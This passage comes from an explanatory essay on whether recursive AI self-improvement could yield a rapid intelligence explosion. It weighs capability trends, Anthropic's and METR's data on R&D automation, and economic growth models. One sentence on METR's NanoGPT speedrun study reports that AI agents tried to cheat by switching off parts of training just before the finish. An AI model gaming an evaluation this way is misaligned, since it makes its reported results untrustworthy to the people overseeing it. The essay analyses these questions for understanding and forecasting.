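| 50% time horizon, since 2024 | METR | 89 days | 840 |
| 50% time horizon, since 2023 | METR | 131 days | 1,200 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2026 | Todd | 4 months | 1,200 |
| Speed of NanoGPT training | Cunningham and Shetty | 4.5 months | 1,300 |
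| Computing used in the largest training runs | Epoch AI | 5–6 months | 1,500–1,700 |
| Software efficiency of language models, 2012–2023 | Epoch AI | 8 months | 2,300 |
| Computing power of Nvidia's installed chips | Epoch AI | 10 months | 2,900 |

The units in this table differ, so the last column is only a rough guide. Twice the revenue is twice as much money, but nobody knows whether an AI that can do two-day tasks is twice or ten times as capable as one that can do one-day tasks. Still, even the fastest measure in the table is more than 800 times too slow. At one doubling every four months, growing by twenty orders of magnitude would take 22 years. Even growing by the four orders of magnitude between Anthropic's spending on research computing and world output would take more than four years.

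The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests into one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Like a chess rating, it has no meaningful doubling time, but a steeper line over time shows that progress has sped up. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this kind of scale until late 2025.

### Why test scores jump

Some tests show much more sudden progress. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup.

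The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a factor of 125, or about two orders of magnitude in under six months. The score can't rise that much again, because another factor of 1.6 would bring it to 100%. Two models that both score 100% could still differ greatly in capability, so a score like this can't measure growth of twenty orders of magnitude.

Steady progress can also look abrupt because test scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose the odds that a model passes a test triple every month, starting from a success rate of 0.5%. Its monthly scores would be about 0.5%, 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29%, 55%, 79% and 92%. The score barely rises for two months, then climbs quickly, then slows, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect a real burst of progress, but the scores alone can't establish that.

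Test developers also have trouble keeping ahead of the models. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the annual AI Index, AI systems now take only months to master evaluations that were meant to stay hard for years. By the time a test has enough results to show a trend, the leading models may be close to its maximum score.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Data on how much AI contributes to AI research come mostly from the AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

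Employees' estimates are similarly hard to interpret. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about twelve times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are not very good at judging how much AI raises their productivity. When Anthropic used an earlier staff survey as evidence in a risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

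Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the R&D work AI does. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

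Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risks.

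The share of the work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index could therefore rise quickly for a while without research getting much faster. Later increases would matter more, because going from 90% to 99% on the same assumptions would raise the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

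Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test it repeats for each new model. Claude has to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

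The 52-fold gain from one round of optimisation is better evidence that Claude has improved at this kind of task than of how fast Anthropic's research is going. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training, because the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The one-week claim needs a loop that repeats such gains, at about nine or ten doublings a day. This round gave almost six doublings, but running Mythos Preview again on its own output would presumably gain much less.

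Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked various models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

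In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

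OpenAI makes a comparable claim, also self-reported. In September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days while people set the direction. The writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw a flat trend. If he is right, the improvement on standard tests has not fully carried over to the work that the feedback loop depends on.

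### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

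METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

The estimate depends a lot on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers.

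The estimated speedup also depends on the date at which the line bends. In earlier calculations, Anthropic found that progress was 1.86 times as fast after the bend if the bend was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it was placed at the next model, Opus 4.6. A slope drawn through a few recent models can change a lot when one point moves.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that reading difficult and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only public models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

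Hardly anyone can check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of data that Anthropic supplied.

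Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. The threshold in its safety policy is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has already seen.

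In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5.

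On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The earlier finding of no twofold acceleration therefore no longer describes Anthropic's position, but the company still hasn't said that a released model has doubled the pace.

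### What agents added to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much AI agents can achieve without human help on a problem people have already worked on. The task and hardware are fixed, so faster training has to come from better methods. In METR's study, which The Decoder describes, 82 recorded improvements had together made training 33 times as fast.

METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, this comes to roughly $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

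The researchers then let six AI models work alone, starting from record 78, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models also tried to cheat, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

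METR summarised the results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. METR did not test Opus 5 or other newer models, or measure people working with AI, which is how most AI research happens.

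Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, offer an explanation for why agents stall. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that works cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still undiscovered is then

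λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term. If agents can reach 30% of the improvements and people make none, 70% will remain however long the agents run. A better model has a larger λ, so progress speeds up after its release and then stalls again.

The speedrun record fits this picture fairly well. A human contributor invented a training method called Muon, which cut the time by 21% and later spread to much larger models. Two of the improvements made with AI systems saved around 1% each, by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by combining two operations on the chip. In a separate project on a similar small model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 of them helped, for a total gain of 11%, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

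The apple-picking model also explains how Mythos Preview could speed up Anthropic's test code 52-fold when Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% on the speedrun. The difference between the two AIs probably matters less than the code they started with. Anthropic's code had plenty of easy improvements left, while volunteers had already made nearly eighty improvements to the speedrun. A seed AI improving its own software would soon have few easy improvements left, even if it started with many.

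### From today's pace to full automation

Going from a doubling every four months to one every 2.5 hours would require the pace of progress to double about ten times. Anthropic may have doubled its pace once in the past year. The next doubling of pace could take another year, take a few months or never happen, depending on why progress has sped up.

Anthropic's employees think they are twelve times as productive, while their models' scores are rising only about twice as fast. Employees may be overrating the help they get, and experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic also says Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. Full automation would end the wait for reviewers but not for chips. Progress could therefore speed up sharply if reviewers are the main obstacle, but even millions of AI researchers might add little if chips are.

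METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck large enough to stop further progress, according to The Indian Express, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would be very fast, but a year is about fifty times as long as the week in the claim.

All the current data come from a time when people still direct the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that AI systems could not yet create their successors but might be able to before long. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises that essay. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or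 rule out in advance. Much of the useful information exists only inside the AI companies, which choose what to release.

Two METR researchers who modelled the feedback loop with seven other economists found that the most uncertain part of the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They think several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

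## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

When AI systems do AI research, each advance makes the next round of researchers better at the job, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* centers on this problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is whether a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to make a larger gain next time.

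Yudkowsky compared three possible worlds to different values of k in a nuclear pile. If k is below 1, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so a self-improving AI soon gains almost nothing from further effort. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it achieves less than he did, because the easy discoveries are gone. If k is just above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If k is well above 1, an AI improves enormously by rewriting its software or taking over more hardware, before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

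Yudkowsky argued for the third of these worlds partly from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. He called this version incredibly oversimplified. The argument also works only if the two steps were similar in size, and nobody has a scale for comparing them. To make progress, he proposed writing down explicit curves of return on investment, which could then be tested against history. Economists have since produced a family of such curves.

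### The research equation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show the two effects with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a computer that never gets bigger. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computer to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down.

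If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if each one needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers doubles too.

The general version starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

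dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Jones's equation can therefore explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept rising.

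Automation changes the equation by making labour depend on technology. If AI systems do all the research, the labour available is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which software uses it. Putting L = C · A into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With the hardware fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^q, where q = λ − β. Growth accelerates if q is above zero, or equivalently if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1.

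Some papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. The threshold for acceleration is 1 under both definitions, so the difference is easy to miss, but other values don't match. For example, if λ is 1 and λ/β is 3, the whole exponent is about 1.67.

Yudkowsky's 2008 equation for a self-improving AI, dx/dt = kx², is the standard model with q equal to 1. Since λ is at most 1, q can equal 1 only if researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find, so the equation is the model's upper limit.

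### The last week of the curve

Suppose software efficiency initially grows fast enough to double every four months, which is close to the current rate on several measures. The initial growth rate g is then about 17% a month. The equation's solution reaches infinity after 1/(q·g) months, so stronger feedback shortens this time.

| q | r, if λ = 1 | Time until infinity | Growth up to one week before | Orders of magnitude left for the last week, out of twenty |
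|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 6 months | 25-fold | 18.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 2,500-fold | 16.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 29 months | 3 × 10^10-fold | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 58 months | 10^24-fold | none |

On paper, a respectable economic model produces something like the one-week claim. For q between 0.2 and 1, about half or more of the twenty orders of magnitude occur in the final week. Whether this would happen in practice depends on whether the equation still holds during that week.

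With the strongest feedback (q = 1), growth almost certainly wouldn't follow the curve to its end. One hour before the end, software has improved only about 4,200-fold, so more than sixteen orders of magnitude have to fit into that hour, the last of them less than a trillionth of a second before the curve reaches infinity. Weaker feedback gives a less absurd ending. When q is 0.2, efficiency has grown by the full twenty orders of magnitude two hours before the end, and is then doubling about every 18 minutes. But the software is already 30 billion times as efficient as at the start a week before the end, so the project would hardly still be unimportant. A minimum length for the research cycle, or a limit on how efficient software can become, would keep growth from following either curve to infinity.

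For the whole rise to take a week, the project's software would have to start out doubling every 4.9 days even with q at 1, which is about 25 times today's pace. With q at 0.2, it would have to start out doubling every 23 hours.

Automation could itself cause a jump in the pace of research. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If this gives a developer a thousand times as much research labour and λ is 0.5, research goes about 32 times as fast, and a four-month doubling time shrinks to just under four days. If r is 2, the curve then reaches infinity in about three weeks, and 18 of the twenty orders of magnitude come in the last week.

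This is about as close as the equation gets to the one-week claim with plausible-looking inputs. This result requires a leading developer's data centres, which a small, unnoticed project would not have. It also assumes that research needs only labour. Eth and Davidson's rough guess for the pace just after automation is much slower, at one doubling every month or two.

The explosive last week also depends on the form of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers dA/dt = kA·log(A), which could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Growth is still faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date. If A starts at ten units and grows at the same initial pace as before, it takes about 40 months to grow by twenty orders of magnitude, and it still takes nearly six days to double at the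 end. It would be hard to distinguish this curve from one that explodes using only early data.

### Measured returns to research

People often cite falling research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found this decline across many industries. For instance, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

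This shows that β is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. An 18-fold increase in research staff is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r is roughly 5 for chips. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they warn that these may be too high. An industry that needs ever more researchers could therefore still grow explosively if its products could do the research.

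Estimates for software are lower and less certain. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared efficiency gains in several kinds of software with growth in the number of people working on them. Eth and Davidson collected these results and added their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The last column below applies each figure to the four-month starting pace, taking λ as 1.

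| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | never |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 5 years |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 20 months |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 15 months |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 8 months |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 8 months |

The figure for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, which runs from no explosion to one that takes ten months. The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, neither of which measures research on algorithms.

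Eth and Davidson think these numbers understate r for modern AI in two ways. Better training methods combine with better prompting and fine-tuning, and software progress gives AI systems new abilities as well as letting them do old tasks with less computing power. They thought each factor might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, which would not happen in a software-only explosion.

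The threshold is in the middle of the range of 0.5 to 2. At r = 0.5, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last, while at r = 2 it takes about 70% as long. Progress that slows down could still be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

The estimates also come from a short stretch of history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recreating GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. That gain is less than three orders of magnitude. Using a constant r to support the one-week claim assumes that r stays above 1 for about seventeen more orders of magnitude.

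### How fast the modelled explosions are

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran a simulation many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the limits of software and r, all of which are uncertain. They give a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined.

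If effective compute has been growing nearly 13-fold a year, three years of progress is a little over three orders of magnitude and ten years is about eleven. Twenty orders of magnitude would take 18 years at that rate. The simulation therefore gives a fair chance of growth at least half as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the one-week claim requires, but that growth could take up to a year.

In their Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, the authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers. They also quote an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold improvement might mean. A developer that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as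 a person. Even that improvement, which is only six of the twenty orders of magnitude, seems enough to change the world.

The simulation may give too little probability to very large explosions. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, its author agreed that they deserve more, because the limits of software are far more uncertain than the simulation allowed. This mainly affects how far growth could go, but more room to grow also gives accelerating growth more time to speed up.

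*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model of the whole economy. In this model, better AI speeds up research on both software and chips, and higher output pays for more of both. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

The conditions for explosive growth look surprisingly easy to meet. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the authors' summary for general readers, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to chip research have fallen slowly.

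These low thresholds depend on the assumption that slow growth in tasks only humans can do never limits growth elsewhere. The authors think such bottlenecks matter in reality, although automating new tasks quickly enough could offset them. They also point out that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. Meeting the condition for an explosion is therefore weak evidence of how fast it would be, and even their fast case takes about 300 weeks.

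### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the acceleration of AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stopped growing. The recent speed-up at Anthropic doesn't answer this question, because Anthropic's computing power and staff have also been growing.

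*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. A developer could exceed 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, and could also progress rapidly for other reasons without exceeding it.

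In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research (the same as r), how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Only two of the three quantities have usable estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Based on past models, doubling effective compute seems to add about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, growth slows unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so each of those 4.5 points has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

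To estimate the actual effect, the authors compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the first model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% needed. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by just under 50%, half of the required 100%.

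The true effect is probably further below the threshold, because staff may overrate their gains and their labour is only part of what research needs. But the authors expect the effect per point to increase, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic later reported a twelvefold gain, but this involved more capable models as well as more productive staff, so it doesn't by itself show that each point now adds more.

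The value of r matters just as much. The authors used an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly growth for all software progress combined. With the same growth in inputs, the higher estimate would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore quite fragile. In a note published by METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say it is meant as a first draft.

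A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrower or shorter than the term suggests. AI might rapidly get better at making AI software efficient without improving as quickly at the abilities needed to take over the world, such as persuasion, strategy and laboratory science.

AI might also improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two steps in training each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient but can't improve the other. The total computing needed falls by almost half, and further work on the first step saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

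Human researchers can be a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Efficiency lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If research requires every task to be done, efficiency alone brings diminishing gains, so a lasting explosion requires AI to keep taking over the remaining human tasks.

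### Whether computing power would hold it back

AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments, which need chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

How much a shortage of chips would slow down a large staff of AI researchers depends on how well labour can replace computing. Economists often describe this with the CES formula, which Hanson used to join his growth modes. If L is labour and E is computing for experiments, both starting at 1, research effort is

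R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one caps output. With computing fixed and the equal weights used here, extra labour has the following effects.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
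|---|---|---|
| 2 | 270-fold | 250,000-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

The one-week claim needs software to improve about 1,200 times as fast as a doubling every four months. If σ is 0.7, no number of AI researchers could provide more than a fivefold speed-up without more or better experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch who cite an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, so that value is not extreme. However, the Epoch researchers admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

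Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether computing and labour are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model but complements in a second model that allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems. The same data therefore support a software explosion or rule out a large one, depending on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. Both researchers later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper describes these results as inconclusive.

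Defenders of a software explosion answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a gain in efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the chips can run, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the ceiling disappears. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running an experiment, and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also learn more from small tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

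This answer works only if small or cheap experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test new methods at close to full size, and developers use every efficiency gain to make their best models more capable, the number of useful experiments stays about the same. Whitfill and Wu try to represent such tests, which need many chips, in the second of their models.

Another reply is that low ceilings conflict with how developers buy chips. The formula is symmetrical, so if σ is 0.7, unlimited computing with the same staff couldn't speed up research more than fivefold either. Computing for AI research has grown much faster than research staff for years, so extra chips should by now be nearly worthless to developers, but they keep buying as many as they can. Critics can answer that larger models need larger experiments, which would keep computing scarce however much there is. The argument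 then depends again on how large useful experiments have to be.

Past algorithmic progress may also have relied on growing computing power because some new methods help only when there is a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once the hardware stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to build large models. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for a different kind of method.

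Chan and colleagues used estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also studied how limited computing affects r. According to an automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, they found that the effective return to labour falls about threefold, to below 1. This follows if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and σ is 1, because labour then contributes only the remaining third. An r of 1.5 would become 0.5, and the explosion would die out. The calculation assumes that experiments need no less computing as software improves, which is the point in dispute.

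People who agree on the equations can therefore still expect very different outcomes. According to *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, the most important unknown in such models is a parameter that should fall as AI approaches the limits of its hardware. Nobody can measure it yet, and it has no historical analogue. Erdil and Besiroglu's intuitions about it differ sharply from those of the AI Futures Project.

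Developers could narrow the disagreement without further automation. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers to estimate how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone helped almost as much as doubling both, a large supply of AI researchers could greatly speed up research before chips ran short.

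## How short the improvement cycle can be, and how much room there is

The research equation assumes that every gain in AI software, however small, immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In practice, the researchers have to find an improvement, test it, build it into a new version of the AI and put that version to work before the gain can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works out how this delay affects an intelligence explosion. He calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

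### Growth in steps

Suppose A_n is an AI's capability after n turns, and each turn adds an amount that depends on the capability already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If each turn of the improvement cycle adds f(A) = A² to capability A, the result is a step-by-step version of Yudkowsky's equation, dx/dt = kx², which reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and then about 3.3 million, 10^13 and 10^26. These numbers grow faster than any exponential, but each is finite. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many turns happen before then, so the turns must shrink toward zero length.

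The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a loop like this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Engineers regularly double the speed of computers. If AI systems running on those computers took over the engineers' work, each doubling would make the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

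Solomonoff's own model was more gradual, with AI systems joining the human computer scientists over time. Let c be the size of the combined research community, counting all the human computer scientists as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = kc,

where k is set so that people working alone would halve the price of computing every four years. If a year's spending could buy, at starting prices, as much research ability as all the human computer scientists have, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and in the 11-year case he expected growth of at least a hundredfold.

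In the simplified series, all the doublings after the eighth have to fit into less than six days. The 21st takes one minute, during which the AI systems would have to design faster chips, get a factory to make them and move onto them.

Ord proves a general rule about such loops. If T_n is the length of the nth turn and ΔA_n is the capability it adds, A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two things are true:

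- The lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite time.
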